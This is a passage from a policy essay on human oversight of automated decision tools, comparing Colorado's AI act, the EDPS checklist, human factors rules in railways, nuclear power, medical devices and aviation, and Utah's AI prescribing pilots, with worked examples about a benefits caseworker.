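Colorado went further in 2024 with an act on high-risk AI in "consequential" decisions. As enacted, it required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess a tool's impact. People who received an adverse decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for another attempt at rewriting it. In December 2025 a presidential order criticised the act and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.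 The 2024 text therefore shows what Colorado's legislators first wanted but is not a reliable guide to deployers' current duties there.

States more widely have given little attention to the organisational side of oversight. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found state committees on AI in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with a catalogue drawn from research on human-computer interaction and related fields. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks and usually discussed risks briefly, as isolated problems. The research literature puts more emphasis on how a tool interacts with the people and institutions around it.

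This matters because the committees advise legislatures, and Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But the study covers reports rather than statutes, and a brief report can precede a detailed law. It also measures the reports against researchers' categories, so a committee that wrote at length about understaffed welfare offices without calling this a risk of AI might score poorly. Migineishvili and colleagues accept that neither researchers nor committees have an ideal perspective.

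### Which parts of the EDPS checklist could be verified?

The most detailed official account of what good oversight involves is guidance rather than law. In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published an analysis of common misconceptions about human oversight of automated decisions and ways to improve that oversight. In May 2026, it turned these into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but the EDPS stresses that it is not a formal compliance tool.

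It covers far more of the organisation than Article 14 does, including workload limits, rest after demanding decisions, independent review of high-stakes cases by more than one person, and investigations of failures that look for causes instead of someone to blame. An outsider could verify some of these much more easily than others.

| Checklist item | Evidence an auditor could request | What the evidence would leave open |
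|---|---|---|
| The task description permits overrides | The document itself | Whether staff feel able to override |
| Staff have a maximum workload per shift | Quotas and time records | Whether the maximum allows a proper check |
| The organisation records and analyses all overrides | The log and the analysis | Whether the overrides were right |
| More than one person independently checks high-stakes decisions | Separate records with times | Whether both people miss the same errors |
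| Planted anomalies test accuracy and speed | The planted cases and staff's responses | Whether staff also catch errors of other kinds |
| Staff sometimes decide without the tool | Their decisions on cases with known answers | Whether they can spot the tool's errors |
| Staff can halt the system without reprisal | Past halts, and what happened to those who called them | Very little, if nobody has ever tried |
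| Users can interpret decisions well enough to evaluate them | An experiment with real users | Whether they have time to do so at work |

An auditor can easily verify that a workload limit exists, but the EDPS sets no number, so an insurer could nominally comply with a quota of 2,000 claims per shift. The auditor would need to compare the quota with the time a careful check takes, which somebody has to measure separately.

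Planted anomalies provide the best evidence, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance, but collecting enough results takes time. Suppose the benefits agency slips 20 wrongly flagged test files a month into the caseworker's queue, and the caseworker clears eight. The estimated catch rate is 40%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If the caseworker still cleared 40% after a year and 240 files, the range would narrow to about 34% to 46%. The agency would also have to keep the test files out of the payment system. The EDPS suggests error detection and override frequency as examples of what to measure. An agency should also measure wrong overrides, for the reasons given earlier.

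The EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, and gives 10% as an example. In the benefits agency, where the caseworker refers 260 flagged claims a month and clears 240, a 10% sample would contain 26 referrals and 24 clearances. If the auditors establish the truth about each claim, they should find about 12 households that the caseworker wrongly referred and only one wrong claim that the caseworker cleared. The auditors would detect harm to claimants within a month or two but would learn little about missed errors, most of which are in claims that the tool never flags.

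An institution could meet the requirement on paper just by reading the logs, which takes much less work than finding out whether the decisions were right. It would learn whether the caseworker recorded a reason for each decision, but not whether the reason was good.

One warning in the checklist directly addresses Green's concern about legitimising bad tools. The EDPS advises organisations not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm until they have dealt with the risk. Read literally, this would rule out the benefits agency's tool, since 70% of its flags are wrong. The agency could answer that a flag is only a prompt to look at a claim, and that a screening tool that never raised a false alarm would miss most errors. That is a good answer if flags do claimants no harm, but not if a flag can stop a household's income for weeks whenever one caseworker fails to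 intervene.

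## How railways, nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices regulate human factors

The EDPS checklist is voluntary, but regulators of more obviously dangerous technology have written human factors research into binding rules for decades. Crootof and colleagues offer US rules for railways, nuclear power and medical devices as models for regulating people and algorithms together. Aviation provides a fourth model. The rules differ mainly in how much detail the regulator makes binding.

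| Sector and US regulator | Binding requirement | Where most of the detail is |
|---|---|---|
| Railways: Federal Railroad Administration | Specified features of displays, controls and automation | The rule itself |
| Nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | A control room that reflects current human factors principles | 563 pages of guidelines |
| Medical devices: Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | For some devices, tests with the intended users | General guidance |
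| Aircraft: Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Equipment that trained crews can use safely, with means of managing their errors | Separate guidance on how to comply |

### Railways

Positive train control automatically stops a train to prevent an accident. Its designers must follow *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The appendix dates from 2010 and was still in force in August 2026.

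Much of the appendix concerns problems that also affect caseworkers. To prevent over-reliance, designers must give operators active functions to perform. They must consider requiring the operator to stay "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, giving timely feedback on what the automation did and why, and evening out the operator's workload. Operators should not have to remember more than three "chunks" of information at once. A caseworker who has to remember a declared income, a payslip figure and two addresses while switching between windows is over that limit. Designers must also test decision aids to establish clear benefits, such as time saved or better decisions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are less explicit about such testing.

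Other provisions are very specific. Safety-critical controls must require more than one deliberate action, a group of displays may use no more than seven colours, and designers should avoid full keyboards for data entry.

Crootof and colleagues present most of this as mandatory, which is broadly right, but the wording varies. Designers "shall" group similar controls together but only "must consider" ways of keeping an operator active, and a company might satisfy the second duty by recording why it rejected them. The appendix doesn't specify how long an operator may be out of the loop after the 30 minutes. Some of the detail is old or confusing. Displays must comply with a 1988 standard, and the rule that critical information go in the centre of the operator's view conflicts with its own instruction to place urgent items in the upper left-hand corner.

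The railway rules also cover the design process. The safety plan for a new product must include a human factors analysis, and companies keep a log of hazards. They also document their assumptions about human performance in a form that can later be compared with experience. For instance, if a manufacturer assumes that drivers respond to a warning within five seconds, a railway can check this against recorded response times. Crootof and colleagues call this documentation a requirement, but the appendix they cite for it is titled "Recommended Practices".

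Each day of a signalling rule violation counts as a separate offence, so the penalties can be expensive. A person who knowingly falsifies a required record can also face criminal penalties under the Code of Federal Regulations. Other rules and guidance cover training and fatigue, which better display design can't fix.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear regulation focused on whether equipment would work. The stuck relief valve described earlier showed why this wasn't enough. A control-room light indicated that the system had sent the valve a command to close, but not whether it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

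President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. It concluded that the fundamental problems were with people, including the companies and the NRC as well as the operators, rather than with equipment. It also criticised the NRC for its preoccupation with equipment. The NRC published an action plan in 1980 and told companies to review the control rooms of existing plants. It also began to require a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed.

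Since then, as Crootof and colleagues explain, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor have had to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". They must also show that they will set up a programme to improve plant procedures, covering matters such as emergency procedures, crisis management and operator training. The regulation leaves the principles undefined and refers to the action plan and later guidelines, which cover displays, alarms, workstations and automation.

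This arrangement lets the NRC update the detail without rewriting the regulation, and a "state-of-the-art" requirement can't go out of date the way a limit of seven colours can. But the NRC needs staff who can judge whether a design meets such a broad standard. Crootof and colleagues described the rules as they stood in 2022. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so the current wording may differ.

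### Testing a medical device with its users

The FDA requires human factors testing for certain Class II devices, which are roughly those of moderate risk. One example is the external cardiac compressor, a machine that performs chest compressions on someone whose heart has stopped. Its manufacturer must show that the design and labelling are good enough for the intended users to operate it effectively. The regulation doesn't specify how to show this, so manufacturers rely on FDA guidance from 2016.

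The manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. For the compressor, these include placing the piston over the right part of the chest. The manufacturer then recruits people who resemble the real users, such as ambulance crews, and gives them the training that real users would get. The participants use the device on a dummy in realistic conditions, which might include noise, poor light and a moving vehicle. Observers don't help, but record each *use error*, roughly an action or omission that the manufacturer didn't expect and that could lead to harm. Afterwards, they ask the participants what happened.

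Suppose three of 15 participants place the piston too low, and all three say they lined up the wrong edge of the device with the breastbone. The FDA prefers design changes to extra instructions or training, so the manufacturer would make the edges easier to tell apart rather than just blame the participants for carelessness or print a warning. It would then repeat the test with new participants to check that the change works and hasn't caused other errors.

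The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a fraction *p* of users make a particular error, the probability that it appears at least once among 15 people is

1 − (1 − *p*)^15

In a usability test of a medical device with 15 participants, the chance of seeing an error at least once is 79% if one user in ten makes it, but only 14% if one in a hundred does. The test is therefore useful for finding out why people make common errors, but it can't reliably show that rare ones don't happen. The manufacturer also has to monitor the device after it goes on sale.

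Crootof and colleagues note that the FDA is less specific about interfaces than the railway and nuclear regulators. The agency asks for an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use" and puts more emphasis on how users and places vary, probably because a device may be used in many kinds of hospital, ambulance or home. Welfare offices vary in a similar way.

### When advice to doctors escapes device rules

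Much of the software that advises doctors does not have to pass such a test. Under a 2016 US law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision or provide recommendations. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

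The FDA issued guidance in 2022 on how it would interpret these criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, objected that the FDA had added conditions that arguably weren't in the law. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. It also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in approach.

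In the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information, so it does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from measurements such as weight and blood pressure. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. This is one of the few cases where a regulator has made which rules apply depend on how much time people have for review.

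For less urgent decisions, though, the exemption depends on what the developer intends doctors to be able to do. The FDA recommends that developers explain plainly how the software works, what data it is based on, and what is known or missing about the patient. It adds that they "may need" to test usability in some cases. It does not require evidence that doctors catch wrong recommendations, although the dermatology study described earlier suggests that visible sources can mislead them. The possibility of human review therefore exempts a tool from the rules that could have required someone to test that review.

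### Errors on the flight deck

Aviation regulators assume that competent people make mistakes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, anyone seeking approval for a large aircraft must show that trained crews can safely do every task its equipment is meant for. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. It must also, as far as practicable, help them manage errors the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. Manufacturers don't have to provide for malicious or reckless errors, or for lapses of skill in flying by hand.

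Europe adopted these requirements in 2006 and the US followed in 2013. The notice that introduced the US rule, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), describes a crew that ignores a valid alert because they take it for another false alarm. The FAA counts this as an intentional error but notes that a poor design with too many false alarms may have caused it. On that reasoning, if a tool's flags are wrong 70% of the time and a benefits caseworker dismisses a correct one, the tool's provider would share responsibility.

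The same notice shows that two regulators can write different rules based on similar research. A pilots' union asked the FAA to require designs that keep crews actively involved instead of only monitoring. The railway regulator had already adopted a version of that idea. The FAA declined to require this of every system because so much active involvement could overload the crew. It required only that crews be able to understand the situation, detect failures and intervene in time. Both positions are reasonable, which suggests that a general rule to "keep the human engaged" would be too crude for AI tools.

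Manufacturers worried about proving compliance with the rule, though they didn't oppose it. Cessna called the rule's content "good and valuable" but its criteria "highly subjective", and expected to pay for human factors specialists and a lot of extra documentation. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, pointed out that most projects modify an existing aircraft and often don't have to meet the latest rules. The 737 MAX, for example, was a modification of an older design.

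### Europe's plans for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now extending this approach to AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes levels of AI that depend on the human role. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. (Level 0 covers automation that has no link to decisions.)

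EASA also writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, suitable alerts and means to override the system and recover from problems. Authorities should ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025 by EASA representative Waller, also lists loss of skill and gaps in competence among the risks that applicants should assess.

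These are not yet binding rules. EASA proposed general standards for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. Separately, EASA consulted until August on draft technical guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time.

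EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in use. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor the system throughout its life. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

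EASA and the FDA also differ on when human checking can replace regulation. EASA proposes that AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on a tool's outputs without such verification, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. The FDA's exemption requires only that doctors *can* review the basis for advice, whereas EASA's would require that someone checks the result. A benefits caseworker who has 17 minutes and the same file as the tool would probably meet the FDA's condition but not EASA's.

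### Have such rules improved safety?

There is little direct evidence that human factors rules improve safety. When the FAA introduced its rule, it cited analyses in which crew performance and error were significant factors in most accidents involving large aircraft. Those analyses show that crew error is a big problem, but not that the rule reduces it. The FAA stated that complying with the European version increased safety by making errors less likely and easier to recover from, but it gave no measurements. It counted no additional safety benefits or costs from the US rule because manufacturers already met the European standard or intended to.

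Europe adopted its rule seven years before the United States, but comparing the two over that period is a poor way to measure the rule's effect. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in both markets, so American crews would have received many of the same designs. Garmin also told the FAA that very few applicants had "truly complied" with the European rule, which makes it even harder to say what the rule changed.

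Long-term safety trends are encouraging but hard to interpret. US power reactors have had no meltdown since Three Mile Island, and flying has become far safer over the same decades. But training, equipment, maintenance and accident investigation also changed in both industries, so nobody can separate out the effect of the human factors rules. Meltdowns were also so rare to begin with that their absence is weak evidence that any one reform worked.

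There is better evidence for human factors methods than for the rules that require them. In a study published in 2001, Laura Lin, Kim Vicente and John Doyle redesigned the interface of a pump that gives patients pain relief, and nurses made fewer programming errors with the new interface than with the original. Experiments like this show that designers who study users can reduce errors on a particular task, but not that making such study compulsory has the same effect, since a reluctant company might do the minimum. The case for the rules therefore rests mostly on experiments with particular designs, accident investigations and the judgement of regulators.

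### Would the same rules work in courts, welfare and hiring?

Crootof and colleagues caution that their three examples come from fields where failures often injure or kill people and an expert agency regulates heavily, and that not all of them involve automation. They accept that such costly regulation may be less justified where lives aren't at stake. Losing several weeks of income or being jailed before trial is serious enough to justify some testing, but a city with one caseworker can't spend as much on it as a reactor builder does.

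A deeper difficulty is that a safety test needs a right answer. A relief valve is either open or closed, and a piston is either in the right place or not. Some questions in a benefits office also have right answers, such as whether the tool misread a payslip, and an agency could test caseworkers on them much as a device manufacturer tests ambulance crews. But two judges can read a risk score correctly and still disagree about whether a young defendant deserves leniency. Marking one of them wrong would mean taking a side in a legal and moral dispute. Hiring has the same problem when managers disagree about what makes a good employee.

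Outcomes are also harder to observe. A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually work out what the crew saw and did, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Suppose the benefits agency's provider had recorded an assumption that caseworkers would clear 80% of wrong flags. Investigators would eventually find that 120 of the month's 260 referrals concerned correct claims. To test the assumption, the agency would also have to find out how many of the 240 cleared claims were correct. It would find that 230 were, so the caseworker had cleared 230 of the 350 wrong flags, or 66%. The extra checks would cost money, but wrongful suspensions are much more common than crashes, so a willing agency could have useful numbers within months.

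Pilots also share their passengers' danger in a crash, and an airline suffers when it loses an aircraft. A caseworker doesn't lose income when a household does, and the agency may save money. A regulator of welfare tools would therefore have less reason than an aviation regulator to trust a company's or an agency's own tests. Even the aviation regulator was misled about the 737 MAX.

Many of the harms concern rights, and human factors testing can miss them because it usually examines one person doing one task. Fifteen caseworkers could each handle their test files perfectly while the tool flagged single parents for mistakes it did not flag in anyone else. The test also would not reveal that a claimant had no hearing. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulation works best when it states why a person is in the loop, and in their three examples the person is there to correct errors for safety.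 In sentencing, the person may also be there to respect the defendant's dignity and justify the decision. A design that speeds up error correction by giving the judge less to read could make the sentence harder to justify.

Finally, a regulator must be able to refuse approval. The NRC can refuse a construction permit, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. A welfare agency or private employer can often start using a tool without such approval, and its own managers decide whether their test was good enough. A legislature could create a licensing body for these tools, but its powers would be hardest to define for those used in the courts. It could reject a confusing display of risk scores without much controversy. But telling judges how many cases to hear in a day or how to weigh a score would interfere with their independence, although those conditions may affect the decision more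 than the display does.

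## Turning human factors evidence into rules for AI decision tools

A regulator that can refuse a welfare tool still has to decide what evidence to ask for. It could first ask what the human reviewer is meant to do and whether the agency should use the tool at all. It could then require a test of the reviewer and the tool together, and check that they still perform well once the tool is in use.

### Saying what the reviewer is for

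Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers rarely say what they want from the person they put in the loop, so nobody can tell whether that person is succeeding. They describe nine roles that person can play and discuss what some of the roles require. The rest of the table follows from their definitions of the roles.

| Role | Purpose | What the person needs | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
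| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt an output to unusual circumstances | Power to change the result, and information the tool lacks | Compare decisions with known answers |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A working stop control, and practice without the tool | Stage a failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the tool reached its output | Compare the stated reasons with the real ones |
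| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Time to listen, and usually power to act | Ask claimants whether anybody heard them |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Power, information, judgement and time | Check whether the person could have prevented past errors |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Presence | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Power to delay | Measure the delay and what it prevents |
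| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | A job | Count the jobs |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of the tool, and communication skills | Ask users what they understood |

The powers people need depend on their role. A caseworker who only explains decisions needs to understand the tool but not to overrule it, while one who corrects errors must be able to overrule it without being punished. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it says its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. This gives doctors a strong reason not to correct the score, even though that is formally their role.

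People can also present one role as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs may argue that its members catch errors, but a more accurate tool might do that better. Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring whoever designs or uses a system to state the intended role, with lighter scrutiny for a well-defended answer and fines for a misleading one.

The benefits agency might say that its caseworker is there to correct wrong flags and hear from claimants before the agency suspends their payments. A regulator could then ask the agency how the caseworker will do both in 17 minutes.

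### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and then get the public, or a democratically accountable body, to approve the justification.

The written justification starts with "red lines", uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is. If the tool crosses none of them, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether the tool is trustworthy enough, with a higher standard for higher-stakes decisions. Green's idea of trustworthiness covers tested accuracy and fairness, a sound measure of the outcome, and openness about the code and training data.

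| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool decides | Mostly or only people decide, using the tool as far as research shows it helps |
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people decide, using the tool as far as research shows it helps | Only people decide |

The benefits agency would probably get different answers for different uses of the same tool. Checking whether a payslip matches a declared income takes little discretion, and a tool whose flags are right 30% of the time may be good enough for choosing which files to open. Suspending a household's income requires weighing hardship, and a flag that is right 30% of the time is a much weaker reason to do that. The grid has no threshold for "trustworthy", so somebody still has to set one.

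The agency must also show that the proposed human review works. Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS could start taking money from people's wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Among cases with a human reviewer, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. However, a rule that required only a human reviewer would have allowed the review process with the 44% error rate.

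As an example of public approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report and discuss it at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for many regulations.

Public approval protects unpopular minorities less well, because most voters don't claim welfare and many want the government to look for fraud. A regulator should therefore require evidence that the review works even when the vote is favourable.

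### A trial of caseworkers and the tool together

Green proposes that developers first test laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap and can expose obvious problems, and then test practitioners. None of the oversight policies Green surveyed in 2022 required such testing before a tool was used.

The benefits agency has only one caseworker, so its provider or a regulator would have to organise the trial across several agencies. It could work like this:

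1. The organisers recruit 40 caseworkers and collect 400 flagged files for which investigators have established the truth. As in real work, 70% of the flags are wrong.
2. They plant some of the errors. In some files the tool has misread a payslip or used an old address. In others the flag is right, but the screen highlights something harmless and leaves the real problem unmarked.
3. Each caseworker handles 100 files over four days, at the usual 25 a day and with the usual paperwork. Actors play the claimants and employers on the telephone.
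4. A randomly chosen half of the caseworkers see the tool's score and reasons. The others get flagged files without them. Five people in each half judge each file.
5. The organisers count the wrong flags that caseworkers correct and the right flags that they wrongly clear, separately for each group of claimants.

The regulator publishes the pass marks before the trial. The results below are invented, but the "score shown" column matches the caseworker in the running example.

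| | Pass mark | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags corrected | At least 80% | 66% | 78% |
| Right flags wrongly cleared | At most 10% | 7% | 14% |
| Gap between single parents and others in wrong flags corrected | At most 5 points | 15 points | 4 points |

Neither version passes. Hiding the score would spare about 43 more households a month from a wrongful referral, but caseworkers would also clear about 11 more claims that are wrong. The agency could allow 25 minutes per file instead of 17 and repeat the trial with new caseworkers and files.

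The results by group matter because review can widen a gap that the tool created. Among people with correct claims, the tool wrongly flags single parents at 3.4 times the rate of others. Reviewers who correct 66% of these flags on average could be correcting 60% for single parents and 75% for others. About 84 single parents and 35 other claimants would then be wrongly referred each month, and single parents with correct claims would be 5.4 times as likely as others to be wrongly referred.

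The pass marks involve a moral choice because they would allow up to 70 wrongful referrals a month and up to 15 wrong claims to be cleared. If the agency kept paying people during investigations, a wrongful referral would do less harm and a regulator could reasonably accept more of them. The provider shouldn't set the pass marks, and nobody should set them after seeing the results.

With 20 caseworkers in each half, the estimated share of wrong flags that caseworkers correct would have a margin of error of about five points, assuming that their true rates have a standard deviation of ten points. Treating all 1,400 decisions about wrong flags as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points, which is too small because a single careless caseworker would account for 70 of them. A regulator that wanted to be confident that the true rate is at least 80% would need a result of about 85%.

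The design works less well for a very accurate tool. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, each caseworker sees about five errors in four days, and the margin of error roughly doubles. Planting more errors would make the estimate more precise, but it would also keep the caseworkers unusually alert. The organisers would have to run a longer trial or accept a less precise estimate.

### Why an override rate isn't enough

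The rate at which caseworkers override the tool is the easiest thing to measure once it is in use. Suppose two caseworkers each handle the same 500 flags, and one clears files at random.

| | Careful caseworker | Random caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cleared | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong flags cleared | 230 | 168 |
| Right flags cleared | 10 | 72 |
| Mistakes remaining | 130 | 254 |

Both have an override rate of 48%. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If it falls to 30%, the tool may have improved, the caseworker may be tired, or a manager may have complained about overrides.

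The agency can distinguish the two caseworkers by planting files, especially if it plants correct flags as well as wrong ones. The careful caseworker would clear about 7% of the planted correct flags, and the random one would clear 48%. With ten such files a month, the agency could probably distinguish them within two months. Planting only wrong flags would take much longer because the clearance rates are closer (66% for the careful caseworker and 48% for the random one).

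Audits of real decisions can find errors that nobody thought to put in the planted files, including errors in claims that the tool never flagged. Green also recommends that agencies check overrides for racial disparities and monitor whether using the algorithm weakens staff's sense of responsibility for their decisions.

Incident reports add rare, serious cases that a sample would probably miss, such as an eviction after a wrongful suspension. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin proposes that organisations report major failures and near misses to a central database. Other users of the same tool could then no longer say that a recorded problem was unforeseeable. Reports help explain how something went wrong, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it happens, because people report only what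 they notice. An increase in reports might mean more harm or just better reporting.

### Utah loosens review in stages

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

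Staging is sensible because it limits how many patients are exposed before anybody knows how the system performs. But passing a threshold only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 500 prescriptions with still no serious errors, the limit would be 0.6%. The limit would be much higher for small groups of patients. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin and none of their prescriptions was wrong, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%.

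These limits also assume that the physicians catch every error. Suppose five of the first 100 prescriptions are wrong and the physician, who sees the AI's choice first, catches 40% of them. The physician will disagree with the AI twice, so the recorded agreement rate will be 98%, and three patients will get the wrong treatment. Utah could get better evidence by having physicians prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice and having a second physician settle the disagreements.

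An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% are randomly checked after that. If all 250 were free of serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 1.2%. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether the system or the physician was right when they differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

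The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, with separate figures for renewals the AI accepted and renewals it refused. The company must also report complaints, any harm it learns of, and its results against benchmarks for each phase. The state can end the agreement at any time.

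In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before review loosens, but gives no figure. It also says that several medical professionals examined the plan before launch, and invites the board to look at the data. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring, but it depends on the physicians having noticed the incidents that occurred.

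The board's role is only advisory. Green's proposal would have required approval from an accountable body before the pilot started. Utah's legislature created the programme, which gives it some democratic authority, but a general law authorising experiments doesn't approve a particular tool.

For a mild acne cream, 100 reviewed patients may be enough to justify the next stage. Few people would accept the same threshold for suspending benefits. Either way, the regulator should publish the error rate it is trying to rule out and use it to calculate how many cases are needed.

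### Liability, senior managers, standards and bans

Htin would rely largely on the law of negligence, with separate duties for the organisation that uses a tool and the developer that builds it. Under the *Learned Hand formula*, which US courts often use, somebody is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin points out that *B* is hard to define when a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors can't. The proposed remedy is to turn *B* into specific duties. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities and train staff on the tool's failures. Developers would have to show that the tool is robust, and both would have to monitor it in use.

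A joint trial could supply the numbers for the formula. Giving the benefits caseworker another eight minutes per file would take about 67 hours a month, or roughly £1,700 at £25 an hour. If a trial showed that this cut wrongful referrals from 120 to 70, sparing each household would cost about £33. Several weeks' lost income is far more than that, so refusing the extra time would look negligent.

Htin's proposal is weaker on developers. When a tool causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework. Texas already has a law that protects developers who do this. But the framework describes how to manage risk without setting a minimum for the errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer with complete paperwork could be protected even if no caseworker could spot the tool's mistakes. Welfare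 claimants are also unlikely to sue, and public agencies often have some immunity.

Splitting duties can also leave nobody responsible for the human-machine system as a whole. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing responsibility between providers and users in this way. A regulator could avoid the problem by making either the provider or the user answerable for the joint trial, even if both contribute to it.

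Some financial regulators prefer to put responsibility at the top. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, see overall accountability as more important than having a human in the loop. UK banks already have named senior managers who are personally accountable for their areas. This puts pressure on people who can change a caseload or withdraw a tool, and makes it harder to use a junior employee as a moral crumple zone. However, an accountable executive who sees only an override rate doesn't know whether human review is working. Executive accountability and trials of human review fit together well if the executive has to sign the trial results.

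Stricter technical standards would reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, and an auditor can easily check whether a tool meets them. They are a good minimum requirement, but meeting them doesn't show whether displaying the score makes caseworkers' decisions worse, as it did in the invented trial.

Bans are for cases where no test result would make the use acceptable. Green supports banning police use of facial recognition and argues that greater accuracy could make some tools more harmful by making surveillance more effective. A ban is easy to administer and can't be satisfied with paperwork, but it gives up any good the tool might do. A regulator that bans a tool because of its errors should be willing to reconsider if the errors fall, but fewer errors are no reason to reconsider a ban based on rights.

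### Cost, delay and capacity

The trial described above would take 160 days of caseworkers' time, or £32,000 at £200 a day. Paying actors and investigators would add to this, perhaps considerably. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check before stopping it, so even a trial costing £100,000 could be good value if it ended a bad project early. A small agency still couldn't afford that. A provider could pay for one large trial, and each customer could run a cheaper local check with planted files to account for differences in workload and claimants.

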